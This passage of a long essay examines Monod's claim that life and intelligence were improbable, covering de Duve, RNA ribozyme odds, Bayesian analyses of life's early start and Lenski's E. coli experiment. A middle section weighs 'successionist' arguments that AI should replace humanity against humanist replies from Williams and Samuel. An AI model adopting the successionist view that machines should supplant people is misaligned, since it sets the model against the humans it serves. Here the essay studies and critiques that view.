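His best-known sentence has the same weakness. "The universe was not pregnant with life nor the biosphere with man," Monod wrote, adding that our number came up in the Monte Carlo game. In the sentence before, he argued that if the emergence of humans was unique, as that of life may have been, its chances beforehand were infinitely slender. But an event can be the only known one of its kind without having been improbable. And something unlikely in any one place can be almost certain to happen somewhere. If life had one chance in a million on each of ten million suitable planets,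 the probability of it appearing on at least one would be more than 99.99 per cent.

Monod therefore claimed both that no purpose guided the process and that the result was extremely improbable. His biology supports the first claim well. The second is a question about chemistry and planets that he could not settle in 1970. The first claim doesn't depend on the second, because an outcome can be inevitable without having a purpose, as when the marble in Beatty's bowl settles at the bottom.

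### The charge of animism

Monod divided his opponents into two groups. Vitalists, such as the philosopher Henri Bergson, thought living matter had a special principle that other matter lacks. Animists extended such a principle to the whole universe and regarded humans as its expected product. Animism usually means the belief that rivers and trees have spirits, but Monod applied the term to the views of Hegel, Marx, Engels and Herbert Spencer.

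He thought they shared the mistake of treating evolution like the growth of an embryo. An embryo develops according to instructions in its DNA. No such instructions existed for the next species, so each new species was new in a way that an adult grown from an embryo is not.

Monod's favourite target was Teilhard de Chardin. Teilhard's *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences* had argued that evolution did not stop with the human body but was entering a new phase. In a 1971 interview with *The New York Times*, reproduced by Today in Science History, Monod complained that such theories made man "a sort of achievement which had been predicted from the beginning". According to Roberts, he was also shocked by Teilhard's intellectual spinelessness.

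Monod suggested that so many people believe such stories because the need for them is inborn. For hundreds of thousands of years people depended on their tribe, and a tribe held together better if its members shared a story about where they came from and why they must obey its laws. Evolution may then have favoured people who craved a complete history with a place for humans in it. Monod offered this as a conviction, without genetic evidence.

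Sutton's four stages of the universe, from dust to designed minds, are the sort of history Monod had in mind. That doesn't make his account false, since people can have a deep need to believe something that is true. The charge of animism also doesn't apply to everyone who sees a direction in evolution. Robert Wright's argument about cooperation requires only that cooperative groups tend to do better, with no intention behind the trend, so it has to be judged on the evidence.

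Roberts, a Christian critic, was willing to accept much of Monod's biology but denied that scientific facts could show that life has no purpose. He had a point, because scientists who leave purposes out of every explanation can't then claim to have discovered that there are none, and Monod himself called objectivity a postulate. Still, explanations without purposes have been very successful for three centuries, so anyone who proposes a cosmic purpose needs to say what it explains that selection and chemistry do not.

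The geneticist Antoine Danchin, by contrast, objected that Monod's idea of teleonomy still had some purpose left in it. In *Order and Necessity*, Danchin (1987) recalls telling Monod so in a "very stormy" discussion. In Danchin's view, organisms have no goals at all and are structures stable enough to persist in their surroundings. He also looked for the sentence that Monod's book opens with and attributes to the Greek philosopher Democritus, but couldn't find it. The closest he found was a fragment by Leucippus, which says that nothing happens at random.

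### Why values have to be chosen

If nature has no purposes, people cannot learn from it what they should do. Monod thought modern societies had not faced this. They relied on science for their wealth and power while still defending their morals with religion, natural rights or laws of history, all of which he thought science had undermined. He especially criticized Marxists for claiming to have found the laws of history and then telling people they had to obey them. The same criticism would apply to anyone who says that machines are coming next and that we should therefore help them along. A later section examines this step from fact to value.

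Monod's alternative starts from the decision to count only objective knowledge as knowledge. Science makes no moral judgements, but this decision is a choice about what to value, since nobody could have established it by science before adopting it. Everyone who does science has therefore already made one moral commitment, and Monod wanted people to make it openly and build on it to form what he called the ethic of knowledge. The book ends with humanity alone in an indifferent universe, where "neither his destiny nor his duty have been written down".

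Monod's conclusion that people must choose their values doesn't follow from the claim that science can't supply them. Many philosophers think moral truths exist and that we can know them by reasoning. Monod also never explained why someone free to choose a supreme value should pick knowledge over, say, happiness. A review in The New York Review of Books called his book a "debacle" that even his philosophical allies would regret.

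Monod wrote that knowledge is there for people to serve, not to use, and he called this ethic humanist because humans create and keep knowledge. If machines came to do both better, an ethic that puts knowledge first would give people little reason to prefer themselves to machines. Monod would surely have disliked that conclusion, but he would have needed some other value to avoid it.

### Prigogine's reply

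Monod wrote that the ancient covenant (*alliance* in French) between humans and nature was in pieces. In 1979 the chemist Ilya Prigogine and the philosopher Isabelle Stengers replied with *La Nouvelle Alliance*, later rewritten in English as *Order Out of Chaos*. Prigogine had won a Nobel Prize two years earlier for his work on systems that a flow of energy or matter keeps far from equilibrium.

The second law of thermodynamics seems to make order unlikely. It says that entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, never falls in an isolated system. Prigogine divided the change in a system's entropy into two parts:

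dS = dₑS + dᵢS.

The change in a system's entropy has two parts. The first, dₑS, is the entropy that flows in or out, and it can be positive or negative. The second, dᵢS, is the entropy that processes inside the system produce, and it is never negative. A system that exports entropy faster than it produces it can become more ordered, while the total entropy of the system and its surroundings still rises.

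A thin layer of water heated from below can organise itself. With gentle heating, the warmth passes upwards from molecule to molecule and the water stays still. Above a certain temperature difference between the bottom and the top, the water begins to circulate in a regular pattern of cells, each containing an enormous number of molecules moving together. For a layer 5 millimetres deep between two plates, that difference is only about one degree. Nobody arranges the molecules, and the pattern doesn't depend on luck. It appears every time the temperature difference is large enough and disappears when the heating stops.

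Prigogine and Stengers concluded that Monod had exaggerated how strange life is. If matter regularly organises itself under the right conditions, life looks less like an improbable accident and more like something matter ordinarily does. They also left a role for chance. The water has to start circulating, but a tiny fluctuation may determine whether a particular convection cell turns clockwise or anticlockwise.

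This is a good answer to anyone who thinks order always needs a designer or a miracle, but a weaker one to Monod, who was asking about heredity. A convection cell doesn't pass on its traits to offspring, so selection can't improve it. For Monod, the difficult step was the appearance of the first system that could copy itself and its mistakes. Heated water doesn't show how likely that step is, though other chemistry might. Even if self-organisation made life certain, it would not give the universe a purpose. The water doesn't circulate for the sake of anything, and its circulation doesn't imply that brains or computers will follow.

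### Human worth without a cosmic role

The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams thought people often drew the wrong lesson from a universe like Monod's. His essay "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, discusses the idea that humans are insignificant because the universe is so large and takes no notice of them. He argued that to be insignificant in this sense, we would have to score badly on some cosmic scale of importance. If there is no such scale, we can't score well or badly on it. The only importance left is importance to someone, and human beings are important to us.

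Williams used this to answer the charge of speciesism that Page would later make against Musk, which is that preferring humans is a prejudice like racism. Williams replied that racists usually feel they have to offer further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, because "he's white" doesn't look like a reason even to them. He thought "she's a human being" is a reason to help someone. People who act on it need not believe that humans matter most to the universe, and they can also care a great deal about animal suffering.

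Williams ended with a story in which wise, fair-minded and well-informed aliens come to Earth and conclude, after careful study, that the world would be better without us. Some humans accept the aliens' arguments and want to help. Williams thought the only question left to ask these people was "Which side are you on?", and Musk asked Page almost the same question.

Peter Singer, the philosopher who made the charge of speciesism famous, replied that people also ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to silence doubts about their own side. This objection is serious because loyalty can lead people to do terrible things. But Williams's story shows that someone can resist the aliens without being mistaken about the facts or the arithmetic. It does not settle how much harm to others such loyalty could justify.

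Sigal Samuel applies the humanist case to AI in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The essay opens at an invitation-only symposium on creating a "worthy successor", where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, objected that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Samuel argues that value is always value to someone. On this view, as on Robert Wright's, a galaxy full of computers that feel nothing would be no better than an empty one, because it would be good for no one.

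Samuel does not want to return to the old humanism, which put humans at the centre of everything and treated other living things as tools. The philosopher Shannon Vallor told Samuel in a Vox interview that successionists are right to call this a mistake but wrong about what the mistake was. In her view, people went wrong by forgetting that they depend on a much larger living system and that their own value is bound up with the value of other creatures, rather than by exaggerating human worth. The remedy, on this view, is to take better care of that system, and handing the world to machines would not do that.

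Neither Williams nor Samuel proves that humans should always come first. If digital minds have experiences, things can be good or bad for them too, so the principle that value is value to someone would include them.

### What follows for machines

If humans evolved without any cosmic purpose, the machines that might succeed them would have none either. Machines built by people are at least as contingent as people. If intelligent life had one chance in a billion of appearing on a planet like ours, machines built by intelligent life had at most the same chance. Monod distinguished living things from artefacts partly because an artefact gets its form and function from its maker. A computer's purposes come from engineers, whose own purposes go back to copying errors in DNA and natural selection.

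Williams's argument also applies to machines as much as to humans. A superintelligent machine could know far more than we do and still not occupy a point of view from which the universe's inhabitants could be ranked. It might matter enormously to itself and to other machines.

If the universe has no purpose, humans have no cosmic duty to build successors or to refrain from building them, and no cosmic claim to the future. The lack of purpose therefore doesn't make it wrong to replace humans with machines.

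Samuel's definition of successionists, as Torres quotes it, combines two beliefs: that AI is the next step in cosmic evolution, and that AIs could become our moral superiors. Monod's argument counts against only the first, so successionists can give it up and still argue that AIs should replace us. Someone could agree with all of *Chance and Necessity* and still think that digital minds would be happier, kinder or wiser than we are, and that the world would be better with them in our place. A comment on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* describes such a view, which doesn't try to maximise intelligence or any other quantity across the universe. The commenter thinks it would be crazy to replace everyone with copies of an existing chatbot, if only because the copies could not keep themselves running, but can imagine people one day seeing a much later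 model as compassionate, intelligent and poetic. Whether such qualities would be a reason to hand over the world is a moral question, discussed in the section on whether to welcome what comes next.

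## Chance and necessity in the origin of life

Christian de Duve, a Belgian biochemist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1974 for his work on the structures inside cells, read Monod's *Chance and Necessity* soon after it came out and reviewed it. Decades later, he recalls in *Chance and necessity revisited* (2007), he closed his laboratories and gave most of his time to the issues Monod had raised. Monod thought life had been very unlikely to begin, but de Duve came to think it was bound to begin on a planet like the early Earth.

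The direction claim depends partly on which of them was right. If life is a rare accident, almost all the matter in the universe stays lifeless, and any tendency towards intelligence is limited to the few planets where the accident happened. If life begins wherever conditions suit it, at least one early stage in Sutton's history of the universe is an ordinary event.

### De Duve's cosmic imperative

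De Duve treated the time before the first self-copying molecule separately from the time after it. Before it, there was only chemistry, which is reproducible. In an essay for Project Syndicate, he wrote that chemical laboratories and factories could not exist if chemistry involved even a small element of chance. In *The Beginnings of Life on Earth*, de Duve (1995) argued that the same reactions must therefore occur wherever the same conditions do, which makes life a "cosmic imperative". He thought a stable network of simpler reactions must have come before RNA copying, which needs a steady supply of materials and energy, and he suggested that sulphur compounds called thioesters had driven this network. He therefore rejected the idea that a few RNA molecules came together by luck and then multiplied.

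De Duve also argued that one freak event can happen but a string of them does not, just as the same lottery number does not come up twice in a row. If life needed ten steps and each had a one in ten chance, the chance of completing all ten would be one in 10 billion. If each had a 99 per cent chance, the chance of completing all ten would be about 90 per cent. Since life did arise, he concluded that the steps must have been likely.

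Neither argument is decisive. Reactions in a laboratory are predictable because a test tube holds so many molecules that chance differences in their behavior average out. A chemist can predict how much of a common product will form, but that doesn't guarantee that the mixture will contain one particular long molecule. The observer selection effect also weakens the argument from steps. No observers evolved on planets where a step failed, so anyone who looks back will find that every step succeeded, however unlikely that was.

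### How many trials are enough

In de Duve's account, chance became important when molecules began to copy themselves and made mistakes. He accepted that mutations are accidental but argued that their results need not be, because an event that is unlikely in one trial can be almost certain over many.

If an event has probability p, it fails to happen in a single trial with probability 1 − p, and it fails in all of k independent trials with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one success, the chance of failing every time must be 0.001:

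(1 − p)ᵏ = 0.001, so k = ln(0.001) ÷ ln(1 − p).

If an event has probability p in each trial, k is the number of trials that gives it a 99.9% chance of happening at least once. For heads on a coin toss, p is 1/2 and k is 9.97, so ten tosses are enough. A six on a die takes 38 throws. A seven-digit lottery number has one chance in 10 million and takes about 69 million draws. When p is very small, k is close to 6.9 ÷ p, so an event with one chance in a million needs about 6.9 million trials.

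De Duve gave the coin and lottery examples in an interview that Web of Stories recorded in 2005. A real lottery has only one draw, he said, but the evolutionary lottery has been played on "millions, billions, sometimes trillions of individuals" over many generations. Suppose a useful mutation occurs on average once in every 100 million divisions of a bacterium. In a population with a billion divisions a day, its chance of appearing on any given day is more than 99.99 per cent. If nearly every possible variant is available to selection, the best one should win each time. *Cosmic Chemistry and the Origin of Life* (Wilbrecht, 2006) describes a lecture in which de Duve said that "chance can be converted to necessity" in this way.

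This is a good reply to the claim that accidental mutations can only produce accidental results. It doesn't refute Monod on the origin of life, because nobody knows p or the number of trials for the first self-copying molecule. If p was small enough, all the chemistry on the early Earth would have provided far too few trials to make such a molecule likely.

De Duve's scale of explanations for the features that all living things share runs from strict necessity down to the "fantastic stroke of luck". Just above that is the "frozen accident", in which one of several equally good possibilities happened to come first and then could not be reversed. The origin of life might have been inevitable even if details of the genetic code were frozen accidents.

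### The odds against one RNA chain

The argument that life was unlikely to arise usually starts with RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA. An RNA molecule is a chain of units called nucleotides, which come in four kinds. Many researchers think RNA came before both DNA and proteins, because it can act as a template for new strands, as DNA does, and some RNA molecules, called ribozymes, speed up chemical reactions, as many proteins do. A ribozyme that copied RNA could have started natural selection.

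If nucleotides join at random and all four kinds are equally common, a particular chain of length L has probability 4⁻ᴸ of forming. The table applies de Duve's formula to three lengths.

| Length in nucleotides | Possible sequences | Random chains needed for a 99.9% chance | Mass of those chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 7.6 × 10¹² | Less than a ten-millionth of a gram |
| 45 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 8.6 × 10²⁷ | About 200 tonnes |
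| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁶¹ | About 300 million times the Sun's |

The odds that the first self-copying molecule formed by chance depend on how long it had to be. A particular RNA chain of 20 nucleotides would turn up in a speck of RNA too small to see, but a particular chain of 100 would not be expected on any planet. The astronomer Totani (2019), in *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, puts the minimum length at somewhere between 40 and 100 nucleotides.

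### Long odds in a very large universe

Totani accepts that the odds are long but argues that the universe may be large enough to overcome them. The observable universe contains about 10²² stars, but cosmic inflation probably produced a much larger region with more than 10¹⁰⁰ stars like the Sun. For a 99.9 per cent chance of making a particular chain of 100 nucleotides within the observable universe, about 10³⁹ random chains would have to form for every star. In the larger region, one chain for every 10³⁹ stars would be enough. Life could then be almost certain to begin somewhere, even if we should expect no other case in the observable universe.

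The biologist Eugene Koonin applied this reasoning to a much harder step in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation* (2007). Cells copy their genes and translate them into proteins, and Koonin thought that research on RNA chemistry had not yet explained how either process began. In some versions of inflation, expansion always continues somewhere, and it produces so many regions that every history the laws of physics allow happens in some of them. A complete system for copying and translation would therefore assemble by chance somewhere, and natural selection would then begin. Koonin inferred that a fully developed RNA world, in which ribozymes copied RNA before there was any translation, had never existed. He added that his proposal had nothing to do with intelligent design.

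On both accounts, life is certain to arise somewhere in the universe but extremely unlikely on any given planet. This kind of certainty does not support the direction claim, because it requires no tendency towards life. A long enough string of random digits will likewise contain any given telephone number.

People can also use the size of the universe to explain away almost any odds against life arising, even miscalculated ones. If chemists found an easy route to self-copying RNA, we would not need the extra 10⁷⁸ universes' worth of stars to explain why we are here.

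### More than one winning sequence

More than one sequence can do the same job, although the table assumes that only one can. In *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, the biophysicist Higgs (2026) explains that what a ribozyme does depends largely on how it folds, and that many sequences fold into the same shape. Two nucleotides that pair up in the fold can often be replaced by another matching pair, and some positions can hold any nucleotide. If m sequences of length L can do the job, a random chain of that length has a probability of m × 4⁻ᴸ of doing it.

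Researchers have searched through random RNA to measure how often working molecules appear by chance. Higgs estimates that some simple ribozymes make up about one in 10¹² or 10¹³ random sequences. A typical experiment starts with about 10¹⁵ molecules, so it should contain hundreds or thousands of these ribozymes. Higgs uses this result against the intelligent-design advocate Stephen Meyer, who calculated that a working protein of 150 amino acids had one chance in 10¹⁶⁴ of forming. Even if Meyer's figure is right for such a protein, working RNA molecules do appear by chance in samples small enough to fit in a test tube.

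Nucleotides may also not join at random. If chemistry gave the right nucleotide a one-in-two chance at each position instead of one in four, the odds against a particular chain of 45 would fall from about 10²⁷ to about 3.5 × 10¹³. But when RNA is copied without enzymes or ribozymes, two of the four nucleotides join the new strand much faster than the others, and Higgs suspects that chains made mostly of those two would include fewer ribozymes. He thinks it is unclear whether such biases help or hurt overall.

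The table makes the odds look too good because it includes only chains with the right form of nucleotide and the right links. Nucleotides come in left-handed and right-handed forms and can link up in more than one way. If each of the 44 links in a chain of 45 had an even chance of being the wrong kind, the odds against the chain would grow by a factor of about 18 trillion. Higgs assumes that earlier chemistry had already eliminated the wrong forms and links.

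### A ribozyme that can make itself

Until recently, the ribozymes that were best at copying RNA had about 150 to 300 nucleotides, and none could copy itself. In February 2026, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues described a much shorter one in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*. They started with about 12 trillion RNA molecules, each with a short random stretch, and selected those that could join pieces of RNA in the order set by a template. After 11 rounds of selection, they had three unrelated ribozymes. They mutated these and put them through seven more rounds, then trimmed the best one to 45 nucleotides and named it QT45, for "quite tiny".

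To copy itself, a ribozyme must first make a complementary strand and then use that strand as a template for a new ribozyme. QT45 can do both, though Gianni and colleagues ran the two stages as separate reactions. Copying is difficult because the molecule has to fold up to act as a ribozyme and unfold to act as a template, and because the two strands tend to stick together. After 72 days in slightly alkaline ice at −7 °C, the yield was 0.24 per cent for the complementary strand and 0.17 per cent for the ribozyme. The researchers supplied the nucleotides already joined in threes, and the second stage also needed a ready-made piece of six nucleotides.

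Gianni and colleagues estimate that about 9.5 in every 10¹⁷ random sequences would fold into a QT ribozyme, making the fold more than 100 billion times as common as any single sequence of 45 nucleotides. By de Duve's formula, a 99.9 per cent chance of finding a QT ribozyme requires about 7 × 10¹⁶ chains. These would weigh about two milligrams, compared with the table's 200 tonnes for one exact sequence of that length. Other RNA-copying ribozymes may be even more common, since the experiment found three kinds among only 12 trillion molecules.

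QT45 is still far from being able to sustain a population of itself. In the standard test conditions, half of the molecules break down in about 117 days, so a population would lose about a third of its molecules in the 72 days it takes to produce a yield of roughly 0.2 per cent. QT45 also gets about 6 per cent of nucleotides wrong. Gianni and colleagues calculate that at this error rate, working versions would make up less than 0.5 per cent of the population, compared with about 12 per cent if QT45 were as accurate as the best ribozymes of its type.

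The supply of materials is another problem. Szokoli, Hingey and colleagues (2026) report in *Cryo-EM of a nucleotide-polymerizing ribozyme enables its predictive improvement* that nobody has yet made a ribozyme that can copy itself from single nucleotides. One copy of QT45 would also not have been enough to start with, because a ribozyme can't copy its own sequence while it is folded and working, so it needs a second copy as a template. Higgs thinks the extra copies must have come from simple chemical copying without any ribozyme, but no one has kept such copying going over many generations.

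Researchers have made progress on separating the strands. In 2025, members of the same laboratory showed that repeated cycles of freezing, thawing and changes in acidity could keep RNA replicating with the help of an earlier ribozyme. QT45 has since copied both strands of a simple test molecule in one container under such cycles. The review *Brave new RNA world(s)* (2026) describes systems like QT45 as still far from open-ended evolution.

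These results greatly weaken the argument that a self-copying RNA was too long to arise by chance, so there is much less reason to appeal to 10¹⁰⁰ stars to explain how one arose. They don't show that the early Earth could supply the right ingredients or keep the copying going.

### What life's early start can tell us

Earth had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago, and the oldest signs of life are only a few hundred million years younger. Many scientists have taken this as evidence that life starts easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011) tested this inference in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*.

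Spiegel and Turner assumed that life has a constant chance of starting in each period while a planet is suitable. If that chance is high, life will almost certainly start early. If it is tiny, life will start on very few planets, and on those it is about equally likely to start at any time. But observers can exist only where life started early enough for them to evolve. In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, life could have started at any point in a 3-billion-year window and still produced us by now, and it appeared within the first 200 million years. If the chance were tiny, life that started in that window would appear so early in only one case out of 15, so the evidence favours a high chance over a tiny one by 15 to 1. In their conservative cases, the window was only 900 million years and life took up to 800 million of them to appear, so the evidence favours a high chance by just 1.1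 to 1.

The conclusion also depends on the prior, which is how likely someone thinks each possibility is before looking at the evidence. Two priors that both seem neutral can give very different starting probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about how often life starts might treat every rate between zero and 1,000 times per billion years as equally likely, which gives a 99.9 per cent probability to rates above one per billion years. They might instead treat every average waiting time between a million and a trillion years as equally likely, which gives a 99.9 per cent probability to waits of more than a billion years. With this second prior, evidence favouring a faster start by 15 to 1 could raise the probability of an average wait of less than a billion years from 0.1 per cent to no more than 1.5 per cent.

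Spiegel and Turner preferred a prior that gives equal weight to each power of ten in the rate at which life starts. With this prior and the optimistic dates, the probability that life starts less than once per billion years was about 12 per cent. They concluded that the early start is some evidence that life is common but is also compatible with life being extremely rare.

Earlier researchers estimating how quickly life starts had to guess how long intelligence takes to evolve. In 2020, Kipping treated that time as unknown and estimated it together with the time life takes to start. He also compared just two possibilities, that life starts fast and that it starts slowly, so he didn't need a prior covering every rate.

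His main formula has a simple geometrical explanation. Let T be the total time for which the Earth can support intelligent life, and t the time before the first evidence of life. If life and intelligence are both slow, all the pairs of waiting times that fit into T are about equally likely. On a graph they fill a triangle with area T²/2, and the pairs that match the Earth's history fill a square with area t². The chance of a match is therefore 2t²/T². If life is fast, only the wait for intelligence is left to chance, and the probability of a match is t/T. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the odds in favour of fast life:

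(t/T) ÷ (2t²/T²) = T/2t.

Kipping took T to be 5.3 billion years, from the first oceans until about 900 million years from now, when plants are expected to die out. He used a longer formula when t is too large for the square to fit inside the triangle, as with the youngest evidence in the table. The last date comes from *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), in which he updated his results.

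| Earliest evidence of life | Age in billions of years | Minimum odds for a fast start |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed microfossils from Australia | 3.47 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Fossil mounds built by microbes in Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in ancient crystals, disputed | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Genetic estimate for the last common ancestor of all life today | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

These are minimum odds because they are based on the assumption least favourable to life starting quickly, that intelligence evolves very slowly. Statisticians often call odds above 10 to 1 "strong evidence", and the genetic date is the first to give odds that high. Kipping found that the odds stayed at 10 to 1 or more however long the Earth remains habitable, and even if an unknown civilisation had already existed 535 million years ago. But the date is new and uncertain, and his margin of error for the odds runs from about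 9.9 to 18.4, so they only just qualify as strong evidence.

Odds of 13 to 1 also have to be combined with what we believed beforehand. We should now give a fast start a probability of about 93 per cent if we began by thinking fast and slow starts equally likely, but only about 1.3 per cent if the RNA calculations had persuaded us that the odds were 1,000 to 1 against a fast start.

In October 2026, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman compared several such calculations in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They found that the formulas look contradictory but differ mainly in which facts are treated as already known. In all of them, once the assumed rate at which life arises is low enough, lowering it further doesn't make life's early start more surprising. Only the existence of observers can exclude the lowest rates. With a million habitable planets, it is evidence against a chance of observers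 much below one in a million per planet, but in a universe as large as Totani's, it excludes almost nothing.

### What would settle the question

The most useful discovery would be life that began independently of ours, whether on another planet or moon or even in some overlooked place on Earth. A second origin on Mars would be much better evidence of how readily life begins than life on Earth is, because we would exist whether or not Mars had life. Totani says such a discovery would point to some unknown process that joins nucleotides much faster than chance would.

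It might be hard to show that the second origin was independent. Rocks can carry microbes between neighbouring planets, so living things on Mars could be our relatives. De Duve expected life everywhere to have much the same chemistry as ours, and if he was right, a similar chemistry would not prove a shared ancestor. Life around another star would be stronger evidence of an independent origin. Kipping estimates that an object from another star system hits the Earth only about once in 200 million years, so nearly all such objects would have to carry life for one to have seeded the Earth in time.

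Laboratory work could also narrow the range of possibilities. If researchers made an RNA that could sustain itself on ingredients known to have existed on the early Earth, a fast start to life would be much more believable. We still would not know how common Earth-like conditions are, and Kipping notes that they could be very rare.

Even if life starts quickly, that would not show that evolution tends to lead to intelligence and then to digital minds. Kipping's 2020 analysis gave odds of up to 8.7 to 1 that life starts quickly, but also odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare. If both results are right, planets like the early Earth would usually produce microbes, but life on most of those planets would never evolve the intelligence to build a computer.

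## Whether intelligence was likely to evolve

Life on Earth was single-celled for most of its history. The contingency claim depends on how likely evolution was to get from single cells to minds. Biologists have mostly argued about this through a thought experiment that Stephen Jay Gould published in 1989.

### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's reply

Gould's book *Wonderful Life* is about the Burgess Shale, Canadian rocks roughly 500 million years old that preserve soft-bodied sea animals. Blount (2011) recounts in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* that three palaeontologists had re-examined these fossils and found a wider range of basic body plans than all living animals have today. Most of those body plans later disappeared, and Gould thought the rest survived largely by luck. One of the animals was Pikaia, a swimmer a few centimetres long that he took for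 an early relative of all animals with backbones. If its line had died out, he thought, there would have been no fish, reptiles or people.

Gould asked readers to imagine rewinding the tape of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, erasing everything since, and letting it run again. If every replay resembled the real history, then that history was more or less inevitable. He expected every replay to turn out very differently. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* quotes him on the outcome of a million replays: "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again."

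Simon Conway Morris, one of the three palaeontologists whose work on the fossils Gould had celebrated, came to the opposite conclusion. His evidence is convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. He argues that physics and chemistry allow only a few good solutions to the problems organisms face, and that selection repeatedly produces them. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, separately evolved camera-like eyes. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, finds the same pattern in microbes, where bacteria and archaea, two very old branches of single-celled life, each evolved a rotating motor for swimming. On this view, history affects the path evolution takes but has little influence on where it ends. He has compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along the easiest path to the sea, an image that *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in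 the gene expression* repeats.

Convergence can extend to genes. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, reports that animals, plants and yeasts have often evolved similar traits through independent mutations in the same genes. But a list of convergences leaves out traits that evolved only once, such as the elephant's trunk, so it can't show how often evolution repeats itself.

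The two men could also both be right, because "anything like Homo sapiens" might mean an upright ape or any creature capable of doing physics. Replays of evolution might never produce an upright ape but still often produce a creature that can do physics, which is all the stepping-stone argument requires.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Bacteria breed fast enough for researchers to rerun evolution on a small scale, though nobody can rerun the history of animals. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. Every day a researcher moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid, where the bacteria double about 6.6 times to regain their numbers. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations, and the bacteria start growing again when thawed.

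The populations mostly changed in parallel, as Conway Morris would expect. All twelve evolved larger cells and faster growth on glucose, the sugar that limits their growth. At least three genes changed in every population.

The liquid also contains a large supply of citrate, a potential food that *E. coli* can't take in when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, no population evolved the ability to use it, although each produced billions of mutations, enough for every simple change to its DNA to have occurred many times.

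Then one population evolved the ability to use citrate. Citrate users made up about 0.5 per cent of it at generation 31,500 and 19 per cent at generation 32,500. They fell to about 1 per cent at generation 33,000, probably because the other bacteria had become better at using glucose. Soon afterwards the citrate users improved, took over most of the flask and made the population several times larger.

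Blount, then a doctoral student in Lenski's laboratory, considered two explanations for the long wait. The trait might have needed a single, extraordinarily rare mutation, which would be equally unlikely in every generation. Or it might have needed an ordinary mutation that worked only in cells that already had certain other mutations. In that case, cells from later generations should evolve the trait more easily than their ancestors.

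In a 2008 study, Blount, Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by restarting evolution from frozen cells of different ages. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain, so the ancestor's rate of evolving the trait is below about one in 2.8 trillion cells, with 95 per cent confidence. Nor did they find any among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. Later clones evolved the trait significantly more often. The team concluded that at least one mutation that made citrate use more likely to evolve had arisen by generation 20,000, so the trait depended on that population's particular history.

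*E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) traces the new ability to an accidental duplication that put a copy of this gene next to a genetic switch that stays on when oxygen is present.

### The same trait in a few weeks

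Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) showed in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* that the long wait also depended on how Lenski ran the experiment. They grew the bacteria with citrate as their only food, or with a little glucose or glycerol and a week between transfers instead of a day. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, and the first necessary mutations appeared within as few as 12 generations. Six of the mutants came from Lenski's ancestral strain, after 63 days. Bacteria without the citrate-carrying gene never evolved the ability to use citrate.

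The extra time matters because extra copies of the gene help a cell only after the glucose has run out. In Lenski's flasks, fresh glucose arrives every day, and cells with extra copies then lose their advantage. With a week between transfers, those cells can multiply, which gives more chances for one of the copies to end up beside a suitable switch.

In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) conclude that contingency played no part in the evolution of citrate use in Lenski's experiment. They say his strain has a broken gene, which makes citrate harder to use. They think all twelve populations would probably have evolved the trait quickly if he had chosen the other common laboratory strain. They also estimate that his strain needed two mutations that would occur together about once in 10¹⁴ cells, and they say roughly that many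 cells had grown by the time the trait appeared.

The Idaho results show that the trait is not inherently rare. But Lenski's early and late cells did not do equally well in the replays, as they should have if the wait had been only a matter of numbers. The broken gene is an example of contingency in John Beatty's first sense, because it makes the result depend on the starting point. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, note that after 30 years the trait had appeared in only one of Lenski's twelve populations. They argue that a population had to keep its potential to evolve the trait until the early competition between fitter mutants died down.

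Together, the experiments show that the same trait can be a historical accident under some conditions and almost routine under others. We can't use them to estimate how likely intelligence was to evolve, because citrate use needed only a few mutations in populations of many millions, whereas human intelligence took a very large number of changes in much smaller populations of slow-breeding animals. But they do suggest that it is more useful to ask how often animals live in conditions that strongly favor intelligence than to ask whether evolution repeats itself.

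### Clever birds and octopuses

Such conditions seem to have arisen several times. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) reviews the evidence from birds and mammals, whose brains began to evolve separately about 340 million years ago. Mammals do much of their complex processing in the neocortex, a layered sheet on the outside of the brain. Birds have no such sheet and do much of the equivalent processing in clusters of neurons. Yet both groups learn by association and make decisions in similar ways, and crows can make and use tools.

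Birds and mammals could have inherited the similarity from their common ancestor, so researchers have compared how their brains develop. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (*Science*, 2025), Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues compared when and where the neurons of certain sensory circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice, and which genes those neurons use as they mature. The circuits do similar jobs in birds and mammals, but their neurons form at different times and in different parts of the embryonic brain. The researchers concluded that birds and mammals had probably evolved this more advanced sensory processing separately.

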